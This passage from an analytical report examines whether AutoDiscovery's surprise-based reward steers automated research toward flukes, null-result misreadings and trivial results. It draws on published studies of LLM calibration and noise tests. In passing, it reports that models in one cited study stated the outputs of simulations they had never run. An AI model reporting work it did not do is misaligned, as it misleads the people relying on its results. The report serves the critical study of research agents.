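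Suppose C = 1 and a parent has 31 tests, one of its own and the rest in two branches. Branch A has produced 8 surprisals in 20 tests and branch B has produced 1 in 10. Their scores are 0.99 and 0.93, so the system extends A. If neither of the next two tests in A produces a surprisal, A's score drops to 0.93 while B's rises to 0.94, and the system switches to B. If A keeps producing surprisals, its score stays ahead and the system keeps testing it.

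The search therefore treats a productive branch the same way whether its surprisals come from real discoveries or from chance. It occasionally returns to neglected branches, which an agent in front of a television may not do. But a branch that steadily produces false surprises will still receive most of the budget if its success rate is higher than its rivals'.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced progressive widening with a rule that compares a node with its children and moves down as long as a child scores higher. They found that the old rule produced wide, shallow trees with simpler hypotheses. The new rule searches less broadly and goes deeper into branches that have already produced rewards. This is an improvement if the early rewards reflect real progress, but it also makes a misleading start more harmful.

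### More surprisals for the same budget

Agarwal and colleagues tested the search on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other ways of choosing hypotheses, all using the same model and the same reward:

- independent sampling, in which the model proposes each hypothesis without seeing earlier results
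- linear search, in which each hypothesis follows from the previous one
- greedy search, which always extends the branch with the best record
- beam search, which keeps the eight best candidates at each level of the tree

AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more belief-shift surprisals than these rivals and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. Its rate of finding them hardly fell over the 500 tests, while the rivals' rates declined. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that running more tests would keep producing discoveries.

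The comparison measures success by the reward itself, so it shows that tree search is good at finding the reward but cannot show that the reward is worth pursuing. An agent that reached a noisy TV sooner than its rivals would also collect more surprise. The steady rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The datasets may hold many more discoveries, or the system may have found a source of surprise that never runs out, like the noisy TV.

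The advantage of tree search also depended on the model. When the team replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, tree search did no better than greedy search within 500 hypotheses. The team suspects that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, which leaves less for tree search to improve.

The paper also describes a much faster alternative that searches without a language model. It runs simple, ready-made statistical tests on up to a million subsets of the data in under ten minutes, whereas AutoDiscovery needs about 75 seconds for each hypothesis. A language model then scores the resulting patterns for surprise. Removing duplicates left an average of 109 surprisals. Agarwal and colleagues consider these findings shallow and useful mainly as a starting point, but they show that a mechanical sweep of a dataset can produce many surprisals.

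Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, measured success differently. They ran AutoDiscovery and several other systems on 40 data-analysis tasks, and had a language model score every claim from 1 to 5 on how well the analysis supported it and on how much it added to a routine first look at the data. They counted a claim as high quality if it scored at least 4 on both. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 36 (9.3%) were high quality, compared with 12.3% of claims from a plain coding agent with the same underlying model and no special search, and 24.5% from the team's own system.

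AutoDiscovery's claims scored slightly higher than the plain agent's for added value (2.59 against 2.47) but lower for support (3.70 against 4.22). One would expect this pattern if a search for surprise favoured poorly supported results. The evidence is weak, though, because Chen and colleagues were testing a rival system and allowed only 40 runs of code per task, which gives a tree search little opportunity to find which branches are productive. Still, the comparison gives no sign that more surprisals mean more good findings.

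### Valid analyses that may not replicate

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the system's analyses were sound. Two annotators from the team judged each of 175 nodes sampled from a run on a single dataset about body weight. They judged that the available data allowed the proposed analysis, and that the analysis could confirm the hypothesis, for 98.6% of the nodes. They judged that the program carried out the analysis as planned for 98.0%.

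These are good results for a system that writes its own code, although they come from a single dataset and from annotators who had helped build the system. They answer the likely first objection, that the surprises are mostly programming errors. But neither question was about whether the finding would hold in new data.

An analysis can pass both tests and still report a result that is due to chance. If a system ran 500 faultless tests of effects that do not exist, about 25 would come out significant at the 0.05 level, and the annotators would have no reason to reject any of them. One of the paper's sample outputs is a regression on 80 brain donors, some with dementia, that relates their last score on a short test of mental ability to five factors. The interaction it was meant to test, between education and the spread of disease in the brain, has a p-value of 0.98. Age at death has a p-value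 of 0.045, just below the threshold. That number is calculated correctly, but another 80 donors might well give a different one.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that the model sometimes introduces variables that are not in the dataset, which could lead to spurious findings if nobody checks. They also call for academic scepticism and peer review of what such systems produce.

### The designers' case for surprise

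The main argument for rewarding surprise is that the alternatives are worse. A system without a research question needs some rule for choosing among an enormous number of hypotheses. Rewarding variety alone would lead it to explore all kinds of hypotheses, including those in areas where there is nothing to find. Earlier systems asked a language model how interesting or useful a hypothesis was, but human scientists often disagree about this, and Agarwal and colleagues doubt that a model can imitate a judgement on which people do not agree. Bayesian surprise at least has an exact definition, and they report that the same findings often surprised both human annotators and the model.

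Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) also appeals to the scientific intuition that a result that changes expectations is often more interesting than one that confirms them. This is plausible for true results, but false results also change expectations.

Majumder and Agarwal (2025) say in *AutoDS*, the announcement of an earlier prototype, that they chose surprise because the improbability of a hypothesis often predicts its scientific impact. This empirical part of the case rests on one study, Shi and Evans's *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), which the AutoDiscovery paper cites.

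Shi and Evans trained a statistical model on about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. For each year, the model predicted which keywords would appear together in new work and which journals would be cited together. A paper counted as surprising if the model had assigned a low probability to its combination of keywords or journals, and as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited papers of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely, and those that were surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

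The association is strong, but it concerns a different kind of surprise. Shi and Evans measured whether a paper combined topics or fields in an unusual way, while AutoDiscovery measures whether a result changed a model's answers. A trial of a common drug for a common disease could have ordinary keywords and a result that nobody expected, and a paper that joins two distant fields may report what its readers would have guessed.

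A bigger problem for the argument is that every paper in the study had passed peer review. Shi and Evans say they expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on the scepticism that new work meets in review. Reviewers reject many surprising claims because they look wrong, so the surprising papers that remain are unusually good. AutoDiscovery rewards surprise before any such filter. The study therefore supports looking for surprise among findings that have survived criticism, which is a weaker conclusion than AutoDiscovery's designers need.

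### Release to researchers

Ai2 released AutoDiscovery as a hosted service on 12 February 2026. Users upload a dataset and set a budget of up to 500 hypotheses. The service adds each result to a table, with its code and a surprise score. According to Ai2, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May, in fields from oncology to marine ecology.

Ai2's main example is a search through breast cancer mutations. The system found that mutations in the genes PIK3CA and TP53 occurred together less often than chance would suggest, and the model's belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The oncologists on the project found the result striking, but the model's starting belief favored neither answer. A surprise score that starts from 0.50 shows a gap in the model's knowledge, which is a weaker reason for interest than an error in its beliefs.

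Ai2 reports that several of AutoDiscovery's social science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. Ai2's September newsletter (2026) reports that researchers at Providence, an American hospital group, confirmed an unexpected signal that the system had found in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a much-studied public dataset. These cases show that AutoDiscovery can find things worth following up, but they do not give a success rate, because people chose which of the many thousands of hypotheses to pursue.

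### An observer that never gets bored

Comparing AutoDiscovery with a curious agent assumes that AutoDiscovery is curious in the relevant sense. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current language-model agents are not. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced the curiosity reward in 1991, co-wrote the paper. Its main point is that a language model in use is a fixed function that takes a text and predicts the next word. An agent built on the model can try different actions and read the results, but the function doesn't change. The agent samples from what the model already contains, whereas a curious agent would improve its model of the world.

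They propose five commitments that a curious agent should meet.

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at once.
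5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

The first four define curiosity about a problem that someone else has set, and the fifth extends it to open-ended research. Some existing systems fail the first. For example, Dai and colleagues reward improbable wording with a bonus that depends only on the model's own output, so it involves no prediction about anything outside the model.

Amayuelas and colleagues name AutoDiscovery as one of three systems that come close to their standard, because its reward depends on the results of real analyses and it picks its own questions, though only within datasets that people supply. They note that the results stay in the search tree and do not update the model. They also credit AutoDiscovery with choosing its next step by what it expects to learn, which seems to overstate what it does. The tree records where surprisals have occurred, and the system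 searches nearby on the assumption that more will follow, but nothing in the system predicts what the model would learn from a test.

One objection is that a language model does learn from the text in its context. Its predictions improve as results accumulate there, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two commitments, but reply that it does not make the agent choose informative actions and that the improvement is lost when the text is removed.

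In AutoDiscovery, this kind of learning happens only when the model proposes a new hypothesis, because it can then read the earlier results from the same branch. When the system measures the prior belief, it shows the model only the new hypothesis, so it computes the reward without those results.

AutoDiscovery's observer is frozen, which changes the analogy with the noisy television. In the 2018 maze, corridors stopped producing reward only because the agent's forward model kept training. With a frozen forward model, a corridor would have produced as much reward on the hundredth visit as on the first, and the television would not have been special. In AutoDiscovery, even a group of hypotheses that isn't random can keep producing surprisals if the model's initial answers about them are wrong, because no result will correct the next prior.

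Other parts of the system partly make up for this. A branch's search score falls as it receives more tests, which works like the novelty rewards based on visit counts, and the model is instructed not to repeat experiments. But the score falls whether or not there is more to learn from the branch. The system also removes duplicate hypotheses only after it has used its whole budget, so removing them tidies the results but doesn't affect the search.

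A fixed observer has some advantages, since the reward for a hypothesis does not depend on the order of the tests and a run that chases noise leaves the model unchanged for the next run. However, it rules out the most obvious remedy for chasing noise, which is to reward learning progress instead of surprise. That remedy helped agents whose models were still training, but a model that never changes makes no progress, so the reward would be zero for both noise and discoveries.

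## What plays the part of the television in research

The argument from the television to automated research has four premises:

1. A reward for surprise pays for unpredictability, whatever its source.
2. Research contains cheap and lasting sources of unpredictability that add nothing to knowledge.
3. The system cannot tell these sources from discoveries.
4. The system's budget follows the reward.

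The conclusion is that the system will collect worthless results.

Premise 1 is true by definition for plain surprise, because two equally improbable outcomes earn the same reward whatever made them improbable. For Bayesian surprise it is partly empirical, because it depends on how far the observer falls short of an ideal Bayesian. AutoDiscovery's fixed prior suggests that the observer falls well short.

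The other premises are empirical, and they can hold for some systems but not others. For example, a system that searches for mathematical proofs has no sampling error, but it could still prove many theorems that nobody wants.

The premises also don't determine how many of the results will be worthless. In the maze, the agent ends up watching the television because it keeps producing reward after the corridors have stopped. The same will happen in research only if the real discoveries run out before the flukes do, so a reward that works well in a short run can work badly in a long one. Suppose a dataset holds 30 surprising truths, the system finds one in every five tests until none remain, and one in twenty of its other tests produces a fluke. After 150 tests it has 30 truths and about 6 flukes. After 500 tests it still has 30 truths, but about 24 flukes.

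### Three kinds of worthless surprise

In research, the equivalent of a noisy TV is a source of results that keeps earning reward without adding to knowledge. Chance results are the closest match to static. A chance result is a pattern that exists in the data but arose from sampling or measurement error and would probably not appear in new data. Chance results correspond to randomness in Burda and colleagues' list of causes of prediction error.

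Other surprises come from the system itself, because the model does not know something or because its code is wrong. A model may be surprised by a fact that every specialist knows. Agarwal and colleagues, who designed AutoDiscovery, accept this because they aim to extend what the model itself knows, and they expect the gap between its knowledge and people's to close quickly. A curious agent would learn the fact, but AutoDiscovery's model is frozen, so its ignorance has the same effect as a permanent limit on the model. Faulty code fits the list less well, because the observation is wrong and the model's prediction may have been right. The nearest match is missing information, since the model does not know about the fault.

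Finally, a true result can be redundant, because it follows from existing knowledge, or trivial, because it matters to nobody. Static has no equivalent of such results, so a telephone directory is a better analogy. Nobody can guess its next number from the earlier ones, but a reader who memorises it has learned something. An agent that subtracted noise from its reward would still be rewarded for reading the directory, because the numbers are learnable.

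| Result | Example | Nearest cause of prediction error | Does the reward fade for a model that keeps learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A useless drug appears to help 80 patients | Randomness | Not while new data or comparisons are available |
| Ignorance | The model rediscovers a textbook fact | Too little data, or a limited model if it is frozen | Yes |
| Faulty code | The program treats a missing age as 999 years | Missing information | Yes, if the fault is constant |
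| Redundant | A correlation with weight in kilograms, then with weight in pounds | Too little data, or a limited model if it is frozen | Yes |
| Trivial | The next number in a directory | Too little data | Only when the supply runs out |

AutoDiscovery is therefore more vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem than a curious agent in a maze, because the three kinds of result marked "yes" can keep earning reward from a frozen model.

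### Dice, atoms, bugs and an antenna

A column of noise does the most harm when its name sounds plausible. Imagine a table of 200 hospital patients in which one column holds the rolls of a die. If the column is labeled "dice roll", a sensible observer might put the probability that it predicts recovery at 0.01, and a significant result from a test with a power of 0.8 would raise this to only 0.14. If it is labeled "stress score", the observer might start at 0.3, and the same result would raise the probability to 0.87.

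A hurricane dataset that Chen and colleagues used comes close to this case. It includes a rating of how feminine each storm's name is, and a name has no physical influence on a storm. Of the four AutoDiscovery outputs they present as representative, three concern this rating. One tested the hypothesis that property damage has a U-shaped relation to the femininity of the name. The analysis did not show this pattern, and the model's average belief in the hypothesis fell from 0.73 to 0.26, which produced the reward.

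This is a second way for an irrelevant column to produce surprise. It requires no fluke, only a model that predicts an effect that the data don't show. It may be common, because Agarwal and colleagues report that surprisals more often moved the model from rating a hypothesis likely to rating it unlikely than the reverse. The hurricane column was not pure noise, however. Chen and colleagues' own system traced an apparent link between names and deaths partly to the 1960s, when all the storms had female names and several were catastrophic. A rival team chose these examples, all from one dataset.

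Radioactive decay can be noise or a law, depending on the question. An atom with a half-life of one day has an even chance of decaying each day, so as long as it survives, the next day's outcome carries 1 bit of surprise, and no amount of study will reduce this. Of a million such atoms, about 500,000 will remain after a day, and the count will typically differ from that by only 500, or 0.1%. For a system that predicted single atoms, decay would play the part of the television, while a system that predicted totals would soon discover the half-life. A system that subtracts noise might write off decay after studying single atoms and never count them together.

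A bug that gives the same surprising output every time is like a television stuck on one channel. For instance, a program that treats missing ages as 999 years might report the same absurd effect of age in every analysis. In AutoDiscovery, every new hypothesis about age could then earn the reward again. Running the program again would not expose the bug. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that repeating an automated procedure on the same machine may show that it is precise without showing that the claim generalises. Some faults could also affect later analyses. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents can corrupt the environment in which their programs run, for example by installing unsuitable software libraries.

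The opposite mistake is to dismiss a discovery as a fault. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found a faint hiss in their antenna and could not explain it. The hiss was equally strong in every direction and season, and it persisted after they removed the pigeons nesting in the antenna. It turned out to be the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe.

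A curiosity reward would have handled Penzias and Wilson's hiss badly. The hiss had a constant average strength, so a forward model would soon have learned to expect it, and only ordinary static would have remained as prediction error. Learning progress would have dropped to zero. Penzias and Wilson could predict the strength too, but they kept working on the hiss because it was stronger than all the sources they knew of combined. A reward based on forecasts does not measure whether an explanation is missing. In Burda and colleagues' list of the causes of prediction error, the puzzle falls under missing information, whose effect exploration methods try to remove from the reward.

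A system without a curiosity reward can make a similar mistake. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a system rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment. It might discard a material that performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, instead of using the discrepancy to improve the simulation.

### Frozen noise and new channels

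Unlike a television, which keeps producing new noise, a fixed dataset contains the same noise each time it is analyzed. If the dice column happens to predict recovery in these 200 patients, it will do so every time the system runs the test, so an observer who remembers the result would be surprised only once.

The system can change the channel, though, by testing another outcome or subgroup. Ten yes-or-no columns define 1,160 subgroups when used in combinations of up to three. Testing a useless drug in each of them would give 58 significant results on average at the 5% level. Agarwal and colleagues tried a fast mechanical search that went through up to a million subsets of a dataset. A fixed table can therefore supply more channels than any budget could exhaust.

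These channels overlap, because the subgroups share patients. Suppose the drug does nothing, but by chance the patients who took it did better by two standard errors, which is just significant. A test on a random half of the same patients will also reach significance about 22% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Tree search makes this worse by extending branches that have already produced surprisals. Follow-up tests on the same data partly repeat the original fluke, and a reader may mistake them for independent confirmation.

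A system that runs its own laboratory or machine-learning experiments can generate fresh noise indefinitely, as a television does, but it can also repeat a measurement to see whether the result holds.

### More than an error signal

The agent in the maze has little more than an image and a prediction error to go on. A research system can also examine sample sizes, p-values and its own code, so in principle it has a better chance of telling noise from discovery, but it may not use this information well. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that current reasoning models do not reliably work out what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. People do not do this spontaneously either, and scientists learn to do it through years of training.

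Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that designers can build in some of this discipline. Their system lists alternative explanations and possible artefacts beside each main hypothesis, and keeps a record of which claims still lack support. When the team removed only the lasting record, the share of high-quality claims fell from 24.5% to 13.0%. The claims were no less interesting, but their average score for support dropped from 3.76 to 3.11 out of 5. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on the system's design. However, a correct analysis of a fluke could score 5 for support.

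Research results also have readers who can reject them, but this protection is limited. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two prominent open-source AI scientist systems for four faults, including post-hoc selection, in which a system tries several analyses and reports the one that came out best. They found several of the faults and warn that people can easily overlook them. The faults were far easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

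Readers also reject findings too late to help the search. AutoDiscovery calculates the reward before anyone reads the result, so a finding that readers later reject has already led the system to run more tests on its branch. Readers can still keep a false result out of the literature, but only after the system has used its test budget on it.

### Does the budget follow the reward?

AutoDiscovery's search formula favours branches with many surprisals, so premise 4 looks true by design, but a later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues complicates this. They replaced the original reward with one based on what the model believes after reading related findings from earlier in the search, so that redundant results should earn less. The system then tested different hypotheses but found almost the same number of results that were surprising by the new standard.

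One likely reason is that the reward guides only the choice of branch. Within a branch, the system picks at random from a list of untested hypotheses. The yield improved only when the team changed this step as well. Premise 4 is therefore less strictly true than the formula suggests, so a bad reward may do less damage than the argument implies, and a better one may help less than its designers hope.

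Simulations can show what happens when data collection follows a signal from the researcher's own theory. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) simulates groups of scientists, called agents, studying an artificial world. The world is a statistical distribution with several clusters in many dimensions, which are like the traits of an alien species, such as height, weight and brain size. In each experiment, an agent sets the value of one dimension and observes the others. Its theory is a small neural network that compresses and then reconstructs an observation, and the reconstruction error measures how well the theory accounts for that observation. Agents update their theories after each observation, and can share data or theories.

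The team compared random choice with six other strategies. Agents using confirmation experimented near observations that their theory explained well, and agents using falsification experimented near observations that it explained badly. Agents using disagreement looked for places where their theory and a colleague's made different predictions. One hybrid combined disagreement with confirmation, and another combined it with falsification. Novelty-seeking agents chose experiments unlike any they had done before. Falsification is the closest of these strategies to a prediction-error reward. Under every strategy except random choice, agents began with ten random observations and then chose at random 10% of the time.

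In 9,060 simulations, the team measured each group's error twice, once on the data the group had collected and once on a representative sample of the whole world. The table shows the estimated difference in error from random choice, after allowing for group size, the complexity of the world and other conditions. The units are arbitrary, and a negative number means a smaller error than with random choice.

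| Strategy | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Agents that followed their theories had lower error than random agents on the data they collected, but higher error on the whole world. They could not notice this, because they could judge their theories only against the observations they had chosen to make. Novelty-seeking agents did worse than random agents on both measures, although in some analyses their error on the whole world was no worse. No strategy beat random choice even when agents could make fewer observations or started with good theories.

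The simulations assume premise 4, since the agents are built to follow their strategies. They test whether this does harm, and it did, even when one experiment in ten was chosen at random. The harm differed from the television's, because an agent stuck in front of static keeps failing to explain what it sees, whereas the falsifying agents explained their own data better than random agents did. Dubova and colleagues attribute this to narrower or less representative samples, which are easier to explain. The simulated world contained no source of pure noise, so the study cannot show whether the agents would have become stuck on one. It suggests another risk of following surprise, that a system may become confident about a small and untypical part of its subject.

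The comparison also favours random choice because the final test uses a representative sample of the world, and random experiments come closest to collecting one. A commentary on the study, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), illustrates random choice with a researcher who studies how well people read charts. The researcher ignores all hunches and picks the types of chart, the judgement task and the kind of data at random, but from a list of sensible options supplied by earlier work. The simulated agents had a similar advantage, because every dimension they could vary belonged to the world they were trying to describe.

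The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova cautions that it is too early for human scientists to replace carefully designed experiments with random ones. An automated system would have another reason for caution in a large dataset where most variables are unrelated, because random testing would use most of its budget on unrelated pairs.

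## Irreproducible results: when selecting for surprise selects noise

The hypotheses a system tests affect how many chance results it collects. A positive result is most surprising when the hypothesis seemed unlikely, but positive results for such hypotheses are also the most often wrong.

### Why surprising positives are often false

Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses and half of them are true. If its tests have a power of 0.8, it detects 400 of the 500 true hypotheses. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, it also gets 25 flukes from the 500 false ones. So 94% of its 425 positive results are true.

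If only one hypothesis in ten is true, the same tests produce 80 true positives and 45 flukes, and the share of true positives falls to 64%. If one in a hundred is true, they produce 8 true positives and about 50 flukes, and the share is 14%. The tests are equally good each time. Only the base rate has changed, meaning the share of tested hypotheses that are true:

share of positives that are true = (base rate · power) / (base rate · power + (1 − base rate) · 0.05)

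Low power reduces these shares, because the system detects fewer true effects while the number of flukes stays the same. With a power of 0.3, the shares drop from 94%, 64% and 14% to 86%, 40% and 6%.

A reward for surprise can therefore select the least reliable part of a good set of results. Suppose a system tests 500 plausible hypotheses, half of them true, and 500 long shots, five of them true. It gets about 241 positive results, and 85% of them are true. A plausible hypothesis had a 0.425 probability of testing positive, so a positive result for one carries 1.2 bits of surprise. A long shot had a probability of only 0.0575, so a positive result for one carries 4.1 bits. If the system reports only its most surprising positive results, it will report those for long shots, and only 14% of them are true.

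This calculation assumes that the system rates only truly improbable results as surprising. If it also rates textbook facts as surprising, its list will contain fewer errors but more results that are already known.

### When finding nothing looks like a discovery

A system can also be surprised when it expects an effect and the test does not find one. Suppose it believes a hypothesis at 0.9 and tests it with a power of 0.3. That is roughly the power of a study of 80 people, the number of brain donors in one of AutoDiscovery's sample analyses, to detect a correlation of 0.16. A non-significant result has a probability of 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false, so Bayes' rule gives

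0.9 · 0.7 / (0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.95) = 0.87

The belief should hardly change, because the test would probably have missed the effect even if it were real. But an agent that reads "not significant" as "false" lowers its belief almost to zero and records a surprise.

This mistake can produce far more false surprises than flukes do. Of 1,000 hypotheses that each have a 0.9 probability of being true, about 900 are true. Tests with a power of 0.3 miss 630 of these and also find no effect for 95 of the 100 false ones. The agent would record all 725 null results as surprises and be wrong about 630 of them. By comparison, testing 1,000 false hypotheses would yield only about 50 flukes.

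AutoDiscovery's results lean in this direction, since more of its surprisals lowered the model's belief than raised it. Agarwal and colleagues also found that shifts towards support were smaller, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and suggest that confirming a hypothesis may take more evidence than rejecting it.

The pattern fits an agent that reads too much into null results, but it could also arise without that mistake. The hypotheses are the model's own predictions, so it probably believes most of them at the start, and a high belief has more room to fall. The belief also concerns only the dataset, so a model that answers "false" after a non-significant result may be right that the dataset offers no support. In that case, the reader makes the error later by concluding that the effect does not exist.

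The original true-or-false question encouraged the error because the model could not answer that the study was too small to tell. The scoring formula gave some protection, since a model that answered "true" 27 times out of 30 before the analysis had to answer "false" at least 27 times afterwards to earn the reward. A model that took sample size into account would rarely switch its answers that often, but one that equated "not significant" with "false" would do so every time.

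In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues added more possible answers, noting that yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs. A model whose belief in a hypothesis is 0.75 will answer "true" more than 75% of the time, so its measured belief starts too high and leaves more room for a downward shift. The published results include the direction and size of the shifts but not the statistical power of the tests behind them, so the share of downward surprisals that came from weak tests is unknown.

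### What a calibrated observer would do

An observer who applied Bayes' rule correctly would avoid both errors. The table shows what this observer should believe after a single test at the 0.05 threshold.

| Belief before the test | Significant, power 0.8 | Significant, power 0.3 | Not significant, power 0.8 | Not significant, power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
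| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Only one of these twelve results moves the belief across 0.5, the threshold AutoDiscovery originally used for its reward. A positive result raises a belief of 0.01 only to 0.14, so it receives no reward, however surprising it was. With a power of 0.8, a significant result crosses the threshold only if the belief started above about 0.06. A null result can bring a belief of 0.9 below the threshold only if the test had a power of at least about 0.9.

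This is a serious objection to the noisy-TV argument. If the observer is calibrated, so that hypotheses it gives a probability of 0.7 are true 70% of the time, then more than half of the hypotheses that earn a reward by rising above 0.5 are true. The long shots that do the most damage under plain surprise no longer earn a reward. Some noise remains, since 36% of the positives that rise from 0.1 to 0.64 are false, but a search that is right more often than not is useful if someone checks its results.

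The protection works only if the observer knows how the result was produced. Suppose an agent tries five independent analyses of a useless drug and reports the best one. The chance of at least one significant result is 23%, compared with 5% for a single analysis. Even if a useful drug were certain to produce a significant result, an observer who knows about all five analyses should raise their belief that the drug works from 0.1 to only 0.33. An observer who sees just the winning analysis would raise it to 0.64 and record a surprise.

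AutoDiscovery's formula does not correct for a model that reads too much into the evidence. Even if all 30 answers before the analysis are "false", 30 "true" answers afterwards bring the average to exactly 0.5, which counts as a surprisal. If the model treats a significant p-value as proof, an unlikely hypothesis whose average should have risen only to 0.14 earns the full reward. Whether the reward resists noise therefore depends on how well language models weigh evidence.

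### How language models weigh evidence

Several tests of this published in 2026 had mixed results. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) used a task very close to the coin example earlier in this report. It showed seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and had them predict the next flip after each one. The Bayesian forecast starts from a uniform prior.

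The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts were frequently too confident, near 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was much more moderate. Using a larger model as the observer is therefore not automatically safer, although these were 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and newer ones may behave differently.

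*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports overreaction in a task closer to research, in which models choose biochemical experiments one after another. The test relies on a rational agent being unable to predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it expected the next result to raise its belief, it should have raised the belief already. The models changed their stated beliefs too much in response to new data, and changed them most after the first results. Beliefs inferred from the experiments they chose agreed well with the stated ones, so the overreaction was not just emphatic wording.

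*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a more favourable result from repeating a 2019 psychology study with GPT-4o and Claude. The models stated a prior, the likelihood of the evidence under each alternative, and a posterior. Their posteriors roughly matched what Bayes' rule gives from their stated priors and likelihoods, with small but statistically significant deviations.

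But Bayes' rule is easy to follow when the inputs are extreme. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival, and it is 16 for a significant result from a test with a power of 0.8. In another experiment in the same paper, 99.0% of GPT-4o's ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models considered the evidence impossible under one of the alternatives. An infinite ratio turns any prior above zero into certainty, so a model can follow Bayes' rule and still be far too sure. An agent that treats a non-significant result as proof that a hypothesis is false makes the same kind of mistake. The questions concerned judgements about people, though, so the models might choose more moderate numbers for a statistical test.

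*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the best evidence that newer models can update their beliefs correctly. The researchers invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the model exactly how likely each measurement was for each class. The model chose experiments and updated its beliefs after each result. A second task was a game of 20 Questions about animals.

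Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested updated badly, giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the models came very close to the exact answer in the simpler protein worlds, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian. In harder worlds that required simulation, the models recognised the problem but sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could write and run Python code, it also matched the ideal Bayesian.

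These results support the objection for a reasoning model with access to code, but AutoDiscovery's main experiments used GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers. The protein task also gives the model every likelihood in advance, which removes the hardest part of judging real research. Nobody tells a research agent how often a study like its own would miss a real effect, or how many other analyses it would have accepted. *Fisher-R1* (2026) found that current agents can make subtle inference errors even in well-defined hypothesis tests, where they must choose the method, calculate the p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

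Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's beliefs in separate conversations often contradict each other. They asked models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for sets of answers that a bettor could exploit. For example, someone who gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

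AutoDiscovery queries the model about each hypothesis separately, so it could run into this problem. If the model initially rates both a hypothesis and its opposite as likely, any analysis that settles the matter will contradict one of the two ratings and can earn a reward. In their later study, Agarwal and colleagues list the model's calibration and how faithfully it expresses uncertainty among the limitations of their method.

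### Agents that analyse pure noise

The most direct test is to give a research agent noise and count what it claims to find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* with GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent. They used 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, from BLADE, a collection that AutoDiscovery's designers also used. To create noise, they shuffled every column independently, which keeps each column's values but destroys any relationship between columns. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times after shuffling, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

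The runs also included changes that should make no difference to a competent analyst, such as irrelevant extra columns, anonymous column names, or a statement from the user that the answer is yes. The team then checked whether the average answer on the real data was above 50, and how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions).

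Five datasets passed both checks, meaning the agent said yes to the real data and clearly distinguished it from noise. Another five failed both. One of these had an overlap of 0.84, so the agent behaved almost the same way on the real data as on noise. The hurricane dataset, which gave AutoDiscovery several surprisals about the femininity of storm names, also failed both, with an overlap of 0.55. The last dataset, on Californian schools, had an average answer of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, too high for the team to trust the yes.

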